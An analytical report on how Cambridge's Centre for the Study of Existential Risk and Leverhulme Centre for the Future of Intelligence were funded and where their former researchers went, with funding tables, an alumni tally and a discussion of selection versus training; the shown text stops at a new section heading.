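# Where researchers from Cambridge's existential-risk and future-of-intelligence centres went next

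## The two Cambridge centres and how they were funded

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. CSER dates from 2012 and studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse of civilisation from which there may be no recovery. CFI opened in 2016 and studies artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s both have hired researchers on fixed-term posts, largely with money from foundations and private donors, and many of those researchers have moved on to think tanks, governments, AI companies and other universities. What became of them, and whether the money was well spent, depends a good deal on who the donors were, how long they gave money, and what they thought they were funding.

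### Origins and remits

CSER began with a conversation in Copenhagen in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told Price that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price then brought Tallinn together with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who was already well known for his interest in threats to humanity's future, and the three agreed to set up a centre. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon expanded its scope beyond AI to include synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering.

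For its first three years CSER was mostly a website, an advisory board and a programme of events. Its acting manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was on part-time loan from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013) that the founders had announced the centre before they had premises or long-term money. The first postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and the full-time team then grew to fourteen.

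CFI grew out of CSER, whose staff developed the proposal. In December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, would fund ten years of work. Price would lead the new centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, while Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley would lead partner groups. The plan was to hire about ten new postdocs across these institutions, with research posts most likely to begin in April 2017. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price gives October 2016 as the launch date and describes ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with at least one postdoc.

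CSER covers every kind of extreme risk, so its researchers have published on volcanic eruptions and climate catastrophe, and it studies AI mainly as a possible cause of disaster. CFI covers only AI but studies nearly every aspect of it, including how to align a system with human values, whether machine learning can be fair, how AI affects democracy, what kinds of intelligence there are, and what stories people tell about thinking machines. This difference matters when tracking careers, because a CSER ecologist who moves to an ecology department isn't leaving AI research.

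A joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), links the centres. It works on the risks and governance of advanced AI, and some people have worked for both centres through it. *Fundraising Success* explains that Ó hÉigeartaigh took over its leadership when CSER rearranged its directors for the 2019–2024 period. Catherine Rhodes became CSER's executive director, and he stayed on as co-director. Because the same researcher can appear on two staff lists, it is easy to count one departure twice.

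Since 2023 both centres have also been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. In 2026 the institute's *People* page had 53 entries, including Sonja Amadae as director of CSER, Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI and Stephen Cave as CFI's academic director.

### Who paid

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden it was a misconception that CSER's famous founders had brought university money with them. Tallinn's founding gift, which Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts at close to $200,000, paid for lectures, workshops, outreach and the staff time spent writing grant applications. The most ambitious application went to the European Research Council in January 2013 and would have funded a five-year research programme. CSER expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if the bid succeeded. It passed two rounds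 and ranked highly in the last one but was not funded, as CSER reported in a notice that also thanked two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. Hiring slipped by about a year and a half. Grants and individual gifts, which Hebden does not itemise, then paid for the first three postdocs.

Larger sums followed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* grant began in October 2015, a month after those first postdocs, and its *A Science of Global Risk* grant began in December 2019. Around the same time, CSER won five years of support from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts from philanthropists. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes took this as the end of CSER's "start-up" phase and thanked nine other named benefactors without giving amounts.

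Some of the later money came from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of evaluators to recommend grants, and in most of the rounds that concern Cambridge, he was to provide the money. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) list CSER, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists AI:FAR. The recommendations do not always lead to payments.

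The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, supported individual researchers in its *August 2019* and *May 2021* rounds. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, says on its *University of Cambridge* (2023) grant page that its support made it possible to recruit a director. Most recently, the investor Carl Feinberg endowed a professorship, which the University of Cambridge describes in *An investment in civilisation*.

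| Funder | Sum | Years | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Close to $200,000 | 2012 | Founding of CSER | Popular Science |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Not announced | One year, about 2014 | CSER's events, fundraising and outreach | CSER |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | CSER research on managing extreme technological risks | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
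| Leverhulme Trust | £10 million (about $15 million at the time) | Ten years from 2016 | CFI, including its partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley | Ó hÉigeartaigh; Price |
| Isaac Newton Trust, with matching donors | Not announced | 2019 to 2024 | CSER's research programmes | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $75,080 | 2019 | Jess Whittlestone, for AI policy research and technical study | Long-Term Future Fund |
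| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000 | Late 2019 | CSER | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | CSER research on global risk as a whole | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $145,000, plus $37,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity | 2021 | General support of CSER and of its collaboration with the charity | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
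| Long-Term Future Fund | $6,917 | 2021 | A research assistant for Whittlestone and Shahar Avin's work at CSER | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 (recommended) | 2023 | CSER, whose five-year director's post the Institute's support made possible | Future of Life Institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | 2024 | General support of AI:FAR | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
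| Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar"; exact sum not announced | Permanent endowment | Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at CSER | University of Cambridge |

The public dollar figures for CSER, excluding AI:FAR and the grant to Whittlestone herself, total about $5.8 million, three quarters of it from Templeton. The real total must be higher, because the Feinberg endowment alone is worth several million, and the Isaac Newton Trust grant and the gifts that matched it could also be large.

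CFI's £10 million had to cover work at four universities for a decade, or about £1 million a year between them, so comparing the total with CSER's funding overstates the difference. The announcements don't give Cambridge's share, so dividing the whole grant by the number of people who left Cambridge doesn't give the cost per placement. Counted from the launch, the ten years ended in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that the plan was to add longer-lasting funding to the grant.

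The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists also give some idea of how a donor who knew the centres well regarded them. In the round that recommended $145,000 for CSER, Tallinn was listed to give $1 million to David Krueger's research group, a new AI safety lab elsewhere in Cambridge. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks, but has no entry for CSER, CFI or AI:FAR. It is hard to infer much from their absence, because the list doesn't show who applied and Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the evaluators that year.

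### Why postdocs leave

Fixed-term research posts are usually funded by grants. A senior academic applies for money to pay a set number of researchers for a set number of years. If the funder agrees, the university advertises the jobs, with contracts that last as long as the grant or a little less. The contract ends when the money runs out, unless the academic has won another grant that includes a salary for a post that suits the same person. Open-ended academic posts tend to come with teaching duties, and a centre funded by research grants has few such posts to offer. The Centre for Science and Policy, another Cambridge body, lists nine members of CFI, and five of them are research associates of various grades, the usual Cambridge title for a postdoc.

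Suppose a centre has ten posts on three-year contracts and refills each one as it falls vacant. If nobody stays for a second contract, it will employ 30 people in nine years, and all 30 will have left by the end of the ninth year or be leaving then. If half of them get one renewal and stay for six years, the centre will still employ 22 or 23 people over the same period. These totals would be the same however good the centre's research was.

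CSER's own funding was less steady. Fourteen months separated the end of one Templeton grant from the start of the next, which was about two-fifths smaller. A postdoc paid from the earlier grant needed other funding to stay in Cambridge through 2019, and then had to fit a new project with a smaller budget. The Isaac Newton Trust grant presumably helped with this.

Contracts only partly explain the departures. People on fixed-term contracts start looking for their next job well before the contract ends, and those with the best offers may leave first, so a good centre could lose staff faster than a mediocre one. Some people also leave when funding is secure. CSER had funding for a full five-year term when Matthew Connelly became its director in July 2023, but by 2026 Amadae had the job. Avin, by contrast, was at CSER in 2021 and was still there in 2026, as an assistant research professor. Overall,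 the fact that most postdocs left is very weak evidence about either centre, and where they went is more informative.

### Whether training for other employers was an aim

The centres' stated purpose was to do research and advise the people who might use it. No founder or funder in the table gave training staff for other employers as a reason for the money. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, traces CSER to a conviction that existential risks need far more scientific investigation than they get. The Leverhulme Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" that would change what people understood.

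The nearest thing to a training aim is field-building, which means turning a scattered interest into a recognised subject with a community around it. CSER's 2019 *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* lists field-building as one of three goals, alongside understanding the risks and having an impact on them. Templeton's earlier grant was supposed to enlarge the community of "scholars, technologists, and policymakers" who knew about extreme technological risks, and its later one included a strand on building the community of users for such research. Price similarly describes CFI's mission as being to create a new community of researchers with strong links to technologists and the policy world.

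CSER seems to have thought of field-building as activities like workshops. When it explains how it fostered its community, it names discussions, collaborations, media appearances, reports, papers, books, workshops and above all its conference on catastrophic risk, but not former staff. Hebden reports that its early plans for exchanges with industry were to bring researchers and company leaders to Cambridge for a few weeks to share their knowledge, rather than send its own researchers out. One can argue that a postdoc who leaves for a government office also helps build the field, because a community of academics, technologists and policymakers needs people who have been more than one of these, and a former CSER researcher in a ministry is a stronger link than a policymaker who once came to a workshop.

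In 2015 CFI co-founder Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that one of the most important things the centre would do was to help make this a field in which the best people could expect "lasting careers", and he cited the ten-year grant as the reason to believe it. He was writing about a worldwide area of research, so a move from CFI to another university or a research institute fits his hope quite well, though a move to an AI company's policy team fits it less obviously. The university also promises donors, in *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, that its senior academics "train the next generation", but any department might make that promise.

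In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Whittlestone $75,080 to study the links between short-term and long-term AI policy "while skilling up in technical ML" (machine learning). This is the only grant in the table whose stated purpose includes training, and it went to an individual rather than a centre.

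## A count of former staff by destination

Neither centre publishes a record of where its researchers went, but CSER's team page does list alumni. A copy from January 2025 lists 29, 20 of whom were still research affiliates, with a formal link to the centre but no job there. Eleven of the 29 have a known present post. Five of those eleven work mainly on AI, three of them at CSER or CFI. The other two, Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas, went to policy think tanks. More of the alumni may work on AI elsewhere, since 18 have no known destination.

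### The rules and the tally

Each person is counted once, by the employer in their main current post. Separately, a post counts as AI-relevant only if the person works mainly on the safety, governance, evaluation or ethics of AI.

Affiliations don't count as jobs. If they did, 20 of the 29 could be recorded as having stayed at CSER. The same rule excludes another 26 people, such as David Krueger, whom CSER lists only as affiliates. Students of the centres don't count as former staff. A former researcher now studying for a doctorate goes under "other" because a doctorate isn't a university post. United Nations officials also go under "other" because they don't work for a government.

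| Destination | People | Share of the 29 | AI-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 3 | 10% | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| AI company or evaluator | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| University | 4 | 14% | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 14% | 0 |
| Not traced after a brief search | 4 | 14% | Unknown |
| Not yet looked up | 14 | 48% | Unknown |

The untraced share is therefore 62%, or 18 people, and most of them may be easy to find. I have not checked the present posts of 14: Alex McLaughlin, Anastasia Chau, Akaraseth Puranasamriddhi, Catherine Richards, Mia Sannapureddy, Jake Ainscough, Asaf Tzachor, Patrick Kaczmarek, Julius Weitzdörfer, Tatsuya Amano, Yang Liu, Adrian Currie, Gorm Shackelford and Bonnie Wintle. Nine of these 14 were research associates, and many postdocs go on to other academic jobs, so I don't treat the low university figure as a finding.

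With 18 of the 29 people unaccounted for, the AI-relevant share of the whole list could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the 18 works on AI, to 79%, if all of them do. The zeros for government and AI companies likewise cover only the 11 people who are accounted for.

| Name | Present post | Destination | AI-relevant | Latest dated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | AI policy | Think tank | Yes | – |
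| Matthijs Maas | AI policy | Think tank | Yes | – |
| Natalie Jones | Policy adviser, International Institute for Sustainable Development | Think tank | No | – |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Associate director, CFI | University | Yes | May 2026 |
| John Burden | Programme co-director, CFI | University | Yes | – |
| Alex Marcoci | Assistant professor, CSER | University | Yes | June 2026 |
| Ellen Quigley | Principal research associate, Cambridge | University | No | October 2025 |
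| Paul Ingram | Strategic analyst, Oxford Process | Other | No | July 2026 |
| Clarissa Rios Rojas | Political affairs officer, United Nations | Other | No | March 2026 |
| Luke Kemp | Author | Other | No | 2026 |
| Alexandra Klein | Doctoral student, University College London | Other | No | February 2025 |
| Catherine Rhodes | No employer found | Not traced | Unknown | June 2026 |
| Lauren Holt | No employer found | Not traced | Unknown | – |
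| Jochem Rietveld | No employer found | Not traced | Unknown | – |
| Sabin Roman | No employer found | Not traced | Unknown | – |

All four university posts are at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden moved from CSER to CFI, and *AI*, CFI's web page for the AI:FAR programme, lists them both. Marcoci left CSER and came back. Without these three, who haven't really left the two centres, the list has 26 people, of whom eight have known posts and two work on AI.

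Counting only current posts also leaves out what people did in between. The Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* mentions an earlier policy fellowship in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where he worked on the future of online regulation. He has since returned to Cambridge, so the government row does not include him.

### Careers outside AI

Six of the eleven people with known posts don't work mainly on AI. That fits CSER's broad remit, though it might disappoint a donor who cared only about AI.

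Quigley studied climate risk and sustainable finance at CSER. The Org's *Ellen Quigley* dates her posts there from January 2019 to May 2023, though a website of organisation charts is not the strongest source. She now co-directs Finance for Systemic Change, a centre in Cambridge's Department of Land Economy, and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Ellen Quigley*, advises the university's chief financial officer on responsible investment. She researches how large investors can use their money to limit climate change and inequality.

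It can be hard to say where a career at CSER ends, as one project at Quigley's new centre shows. According to Building Bridges' *Lily Tomson*, Quigley's colleague Tomson leads work on a global bond index that addresses the expansion of fossil fuels. (A bond index is a list of bonds that many funds copy when buying, so leaving a company off it can make it harder for that company to borrow.) In August 2026, Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* credited a bond-index project to an unnamed CSER researcher. This is probably the same project, in which case CSER is still getting credit for work now done in another department.

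Jones also works on climate, but outside Cambridge. At CSER she studied how global injustice might contribute to catastrophic risk, and how countries discuss fossil fuel production in their reports under the Paris Agreement. CSER's *Natalie Jones* now places her at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, where she tries to persuade governments to phase down oil and gas production fairly. She had written for the institute's *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* since 2017. Her move counts in the tally as one to a think tank, but not as AI-relevant.

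Ingram had the longest career before CSER of anyone in this group. He ran the British American Security Information Council, which works on nuclear disarmament, from 2007 to 2019, and then helped the Swedish foreign ministry develop the approach behind the Stockholm Initiative, a disarmament effort by 16 countries. By February 2022 he was an academic programme manager at CSER. Oxford Process' *Paul Ingram* now lists him as a strategic analyst and describes his long experience of trying to reduce nuclear risks and conflict between great powers.

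Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist, joined CSER in March 2020 (Cessou, 2020, *ADEL Portrait*). She had already advised policymakers at an agency of Peru's environment ministry, the European Commission and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She is now at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, where she helps governments carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. *Clarissa Rios Rojas* (Policy Center for the New South) lists AI-enabled biology among her interests, which makes her a borderline case, but her main job is supporting the convention.

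Kemp is the independent writer of the group. Before joining CSER, he was a senior economist at the consultancy Vivid Economics. At CSER he studied how catastrophic risks are connected and how to foresee them. He then held a fellowship at the University of Notre Dame in 2023–24, listed in NDIAS's *Luke Kemp*, and wrote *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse. Sydney Writers' Festival's *Luke Kemp* calls the book a bestseller and lists only one current position for him, research affiliate at CSER. The book's subject is close to what he studied there, so one could reasonably count it as a product of the centre, even though it isn't a job.

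Klein, a former research assistant on biological security, went on to a doctorate in science, engineering and public policy, according to CSER's *Alexandra Klein*. That record dates from February 2025, so she may have finished it since.

CSER's *Catherine Rhodes* says that Rhodes was executive director from 2019 to 2021, after three years as an academic project manager, and is now an affiliate of both CSER and a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College. Neither it nor her CSaP profile from June 2026 names an employer. She is therefore among the untraced, along with Holt (who worked on biological risks), Rietveld (who studied the lessons of COVID-19) and Roman.

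### Departures since January 2025

Two people have clearly left CSER since the list appeared. One is Matthew Connelly, who was director before Sonja Amadae. The other is Haydn Belfield, who was an academic project manager at CSER when the list appeared. He has also been a research fellow at CFI and now belongs under "AI companies and evaluators", where he would be the first entry. Adding both would bring the list to 31.

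Ten other people who held research or leadership posts in January 2025 are missing from the Institute for Technology and Humanity's May 2026 list of 27 academic staff. They include the deputy director, Jessica Bland, and long-serving researchers such as SJ Beard and Lalitha Sundaram. Their absence doesn't prove that they left, because Marcoci is missing from the same list and was an assistant professor at CSER a month later. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a list of members from August 2026, still includes seven of the ten. But it also includes Kemp and Weitzdörfer as research associates, although CSER had moved both to its alumni list by January 2025. Since neither list reliably shows who has left, it is safer to leave the ten out of the count.

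Some people have also moved in the other direction. Amadae and Charlotte Hammer were only affiliates of CSER in January 2025, and CSaP now lists Hammer as an assistant professor.

### What distorts the count

Out-of-date official biographies mostly make people seem to have stayed. In August 2026 CSaP's profile of Rios Rojas still listed her as a research associate at CSER, months after other organisations had listed her at the United Nations. Kemp's publishers describe his position differently. *Luke Kemp*, on Penguin's New Zealand site, calls him a research associate, while Penguin Random House's *Luke Kemp* calls him an affiliate.

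A recently edited list may still contain errors. Between November 2025 and August 2026, somebody removed Klein and Rietveld from CSaP's list of CSER members and corrected Ó hÉigeartaigh's title, which was years out of date, but left Kemp's entry unchanged.

On her CSER page, Rios Rojas says she hopes to join an organisation working on AI strategy, policy and ethics. Anyone who coded her career from that page would probably record a move into AI policy, but she went into biological disarmament.

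People with prominent jobs are also easier to find. Festivals, publishers and conferences all print biographies of their speakers and authors, while a civil servant or a company analyst may have no public profile at all. This is a reason not to assume that the 18 untraced people are spread across destinations in the same way as the eleven. Rhodes shows that seniority is no guarantee of being found, but on the whole I'd expect

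 the known careers to look better than the missing ones.

Research assistants are the most likely to go untraced. Of the six on the list, only Klein has a known destination, though this is largely because the other five are among those not yet looked up. Assistants also tend to have short contracts and few publications, so they are hard to trace even when someone looks.

The true number of former staff is probably somewhat above 29, because the list omits some people. European Leadership Network's *Kayla Lucero-Matteucci* describes her as working jointly for CSER and CFI, but CSER's January 2025 page doesn't name her as staff, affiliate or alumna. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, written in February 2020, records four new hires and four more posts being filled, and with that much turnover the list could easily have missed a few people on short contracts.

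### Why CFI has no equivalent figure

CFI doesn't publish a comparable list, and a November 2025 copy of its people page has no alumni section. The page still lists some former staff as associate fellows, with their old jobs in brackets, including a research fellow who left in 2020 and a research assistant who left in September 2020. But dozens of other associate fellows have no such note, and former staff who didn't keep a link to the centre wouldn't appear.

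CFI has made one general claim about its former staff's careers. In a job advertisement from early 2023, it said that they had gone on to "tenure and other positions" at institutions including Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford, but it gave no names, dates or numbers. Ten former researchers in good jobs would be a much more impressive result if twelve had left than if sixty had. CFI hasn't said how many left, so this report can give only named cases, without percentages.

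## What researchers brought to Cambridge and what they gained there

Even a complete list of everyone who left CFI wouldn't show how much the centre influenced their later jobs, because it wouldn't separate selection from training. If a centre selects people who are already heading into AI policy, many of them will end up there even if it teaches them nothing. Training here means any change the centre made to what people could do or who would hire them, so it includes contacts and a Cambridge job title as well as skills. Most careers probably involve both selection and training.

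Nearly all the evidence comes from the centres and the researchers themselves, in website interviews, periodic reports and short biographies. People rarely use a staff profile to say that the job made no difference, so these sources may overstate what researchers gained at Cambridge. They will also tend to overstate how much the centres selected people who were already skilled, because earlier jobs leave dated records and most skills learned at work don't. Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at CSER, warned in his interview with the centre that any account of his route there "misses much of the serendipity along the way".

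### Earlier careers

Haydn Belfield is the clearest case of selection. He told CSER that his interest in extreme risks began in 2003, when his parents gave him a book by Martin Rees. After studying politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, he worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to help others. He then worked for several Labour MPs, one in the Shadow Cabinet, and in 2016 co-wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Finnish government. Later that year CSER advertised for a project manager with policy, fundraising and research experience. Belfield had policy and research experience, and probably fundraising experience too, since his CSER staff profile lists him as the charity's first development director.

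He wasn't the only recruit with a political background. CSER's *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate* mentions Beard's experience in UK policy and politics, as well as an almost entirely theoretical doctorate in population ethics.

Charlotte Stix had already worked on AI policy at the European Commission when she came to CFI. She was in its AI and robotics unit in 2017–18, after a year working on emerging technologies at the World Future Council, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte STIX*. CSaP says she oversaw projects worth €18 million there and contributed to the EU's AI strategy. After CFI she coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to INFORMATIK 2021's *Charlotte Stix*. That role was similar enough to her earlier job that she might well have got it without her time in Cambridge.

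The same is true of Clarissa Rios Rojas, who now works at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. When CSER announced her appointment in 2020, it said she had already contributed to projects at that office.

Jess Whittlestone's case is less clear. Before her doctorate in behavioural science, she played a key role in developing the coaching and research of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity linked to effective altruism, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a biography on a website about effective altruism. During the doctorate she worked part-time for a year at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), she recalls that she advised government departments there on data science and machine learning, and noticed how keen officials were to use tools they didn't really understand. She was already fairly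 sure that AI would have enormous effects on society when CFI advertised a postdoc in AI policy in early 2018. TIME dates her work on AI policy from that year. So CFI turned a side interest into a full-time job, but she already had the interest and had advised officials before she arrived.

Of the four researchers whose backgrounds are easiest to compare (Belfield, Stix, Whittlestone and Shahar Avin), Avin changed direction the most. According to his CSER profile, he wrote a Cambridge thesis on how to allocate public money to research projects, and has also worked as a software engineer at a large corporation and at start-ups in Israel and Cambridge. Neither seems to have been about the dangers of AI. He went on to lead work on those dangers at CSER itself, so his career is better evidence that a post there could change someone's field than that it could get them hired elsewhere.

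Maas is harder to classify because CSER influenced his career before it employed him. While working at a Dutch think tank in 2014, he attended a workshop by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that broadened his interest from nuclear weapons to extreme risks in general. Two years later he gave a student talk at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk and met Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar from Copenhagen who became his doctoral supervisor. Maas credits CSER with a "key role" in his move into academic research. He already looked like an AI governance researcher when he applied for a job there, so comparing his CV before and after the job would miss CSER's earlier influence.

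### What a post supplied

Most basically, a post gave researchers time. By spring 2019, roughly a year after CFI advertised her job, Whittlestone was the lead author of a major report on the ethics of algorithms and AI. CSER told its management board that the report surveyed about a dozen sets of AI principles and argued that researchers should now study the tensions between them in practice. This work would have been hard to do in a part-time consulting job. But the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant, which was partly for technical study, went to Whittlestone personally, so the centres didn't pay for all of her time to learn.

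Avin changed fields more gradually. CSER's publications list for the same period includes his paper on funding science by lottery, which continued the work of his thesis, though by then he had also co-written a large report on the malicious use of AI.

That report had 26 authors, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A 2020 report on how AI developers could support claims about their systems with evidence had 59 authors, including Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stix. An employer can't learn much about someone from their name in a list of 59, but can learn more from a lead role. Avin was co-lead author of both reports, according to ai@cam's *Shahar Avin*. For the others, the main benefit may have been getting to know people at AI companies and other institutes while drafting.

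Joint authorship seems to have mattered most for Whittlestone. In 2021 she and Belfield co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with nine others, including Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran CLTR. Her profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the report. In 2022 CLTR made Whittlestone one of its first two hires beyond its founding team, so her new bosses had already seen her work. This looks like a benefit of the Cambridge post, but she and Belfield had both worked for effective altruism organisations before Cambridge and may have joined the report through people they knew from those years.

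Researchers also met many officials. In 2019 they met regularly with senior civil servants through a fellowship programme run by the Centre for Science and Policy. That December, Avin, Belfield and two colleagues presented at the annual conference of the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. The fullest account of such work is *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, who surveyed nine CSER researchers, interviewed six and held a focus group with 26. They list 51 organisations or groups of organisations that CSER had worked with, including the Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization, OpenAI and DeepMind.

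They describe practical skills. Someone who helps set up a parliamentary group learns how Parliament works, how to pitch to politicians and how to track which ones might be interested. Someone who advises the Cabinet Office learns to stick to a script and to back up recommendations with evidence. Most of these skills were learned on the job. The report says researchers don't need a course before they start, because many academics learn from experience, and it suggests building staff skills through journal clubs and talks on successful projects.

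CSER made at least one attempt to teach its staff directly. In 2019 Rumtin Sepasspour, a foreign policy adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, was due to spend four months there improving its researchers' ability to develop policy ideas. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, was to be at CSER about one day a week, which would give researchers a chance to try out their ideas on him. Postdocs in ordinary philosophy departments don't usually have that opportunity.

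Rios Rojas and colleagues count "potential future career options" among the benefits of policy work, along with new contacts and paid consultancy. They also list a drawback for people who want to stay in universities. Policy work takes time away from writing papers, and applications for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work. Policy work could therefore help someone get a think-tank job but hurt their chances of a lectureship.

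Workshops and scenario exercises brought researchers into contact with AI companies. By spring 2019 Avin had run more than a dozen role-playing exercises about how AI might develop, some with people from leading AI labs. That April he also co-led a two-day workshop on ways to build trust in AI development, which presumably fed into the 59-author report a year later. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes a six-month series of discussions and readings that Alexa Hagerty ran with people working in industry. The stated purpose of Avin's exercises was to explore possible futures and educate the participants, so any training of CSER's own staff was a by-product. Still, such events may have given staff practice in running difficult discussions among people from rival companies, which is a useful skill for a policy job.

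Finally, a post at the centres gave researchers a Cambridge title. When CLTR announced Whittlestone's appointment, it cited her senior post at Cambridge, her role as deputy director of AI:FAR, her publications and her advice to government bodies. It also mentioned her degrees, but not the Behavioural Insights Team or 80,000 Hours. This is the best evidence that an employer valued her work at the centres, although the reasons CLTR hired her may differ from what it chose to advertise. CLTR's chief executive, Mercer, praised the "academic calibre, policy understanding and leadership experience" of the two new hires. Whittlestone probably had some of that policy understanding before 2018, but at least part of her leadership experience must have come from her job as deputy director.

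### The summer visitors

CSER's summer visitors stay for only a few months, which is too little time to build up a long list of publications. If they did well afterwards, CSER's selection of them is a more likely explanation than the stay itself. CSER's February 2020 report lists the four people it hosted in summer 2019 and what each produced.

| Visitor | Work at CSER | Later post |
|---|---|---|
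| Ross Gruetzemacher | Two papers, one with Avin and one with Whittlestone; development of Avin's scenario exercise | Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute |
| Amritha Jayanti | Report with Avin on lethal autonomous weapons and gaps in accountability | Harvard's Belfer Center |
| Nathaniel Cooke | Substantial contributions to Luke Kemp's "Rise and Fall" database | Not traced |
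| Siebe Rozendal | Report on eight uncertainties about catastrophic and existential risk | Not traced |

Jayanti was a plausible candidate for Harvard before she arrived in Cambridge, so her move to its Belfer Center, a research centre for science and international affairs, may not have been due to the scheme. CSER's profile of her from that summer shows that she already had a degree in science and technology policy, and had worked as a policy researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington and as a product manager at a start-up. The report with Avin may have helped, as it gave her recent work on a security topic with a Cambridge co-author. Rios Rojas and her colleagues later included the Belfer Center among the organisations CSER had worked with, but Jayanti may have created that link rather than benefited from it.

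Gruetzemacher had also chosen his subject independently. According to CSER's *Ross Gruetzemacher*, he wrote his doctorate at Auburn University on forecasting transformative AI and travelled to more than 25 AI conferences for it. He seems to have picked up Avin's scenario exercise at CSER. In 2023 he told the Foresight Institute that he was a senior game master for the exercise, by then called *Intelligence Rising*. This is probably the most concrete sign of training in any of these careers, because he worked on the exercise at CSER and was still using it four years later.

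CSER thought the visits had worked well and considered running a remote version in 2020. The visits may also have benefited the hosts. Whittlestone and Avin went on to supervise Shivam Patel, an undergraduate from India who was modelling the AI industry at CSER until April 2020. Universities and think tanks both look for supervising experience.

CSER openly used some of its other work with junior people to find and steer talent. It supported a student reading group on AI safety in the hope that members would consider careers in the field, and planned a journal issue partly to "help us identify future talent". If these efforts worked, some of the people who seemed already prepared when they applied for jobs had taken part in CSER's reading groups and conferences, as Maas had.

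### What would tell selection from training

The best evidence would come from the careers of people who nearly got the jobs. A centre could look up the runners-up from each hiring round five years later and compare them with the people it hired. If the runners-up had done just as well in AI policy, selection would explain most of the centre's record.

Small samples would be a serious problem. Suppose a centre had filled 20 posts and could trace two runners-up for each. If half of those hired later worked in AI policy and 40% of the runners-up did, the ten-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Some runners-up would also have taken similar jobs at Oxford or elsewhere, which would make Cambridge's training look less useful than it was. The comparison also wouldn't separate the skills gained there from the value of the Cambridge name. Someone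 would have to ask later employers why they hired people.

There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for CSER or CFI. ERA, a separate fellowship programme for junior researchers interested in existential risk, has been more explicit about the problem. It cautioned that its published profiles of former fellows weren't proof of its impact, and said it was carrying out its own evaluation. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now includes a testimonial from a 2025 fellow who credits the programme with "a big counterfactual impact". The fellow may be right, but nobody can observe the career they would have had without ERA, and an organisation is unlikely to publish testimonials from people who thought it made no difference.

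In interviews for CSER's *Pathways* report, Rios Rojas and her colleagues asked six researchers whether they had advised policymakers before joining, and "how, when, and where" they had developed the skills they used. They also asked a policymaker and someone who connects researchers with government what had made them trust a particular academic. The report combines the interviews into general advice and does not give the individual answers.

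## Moves to policy think tanks

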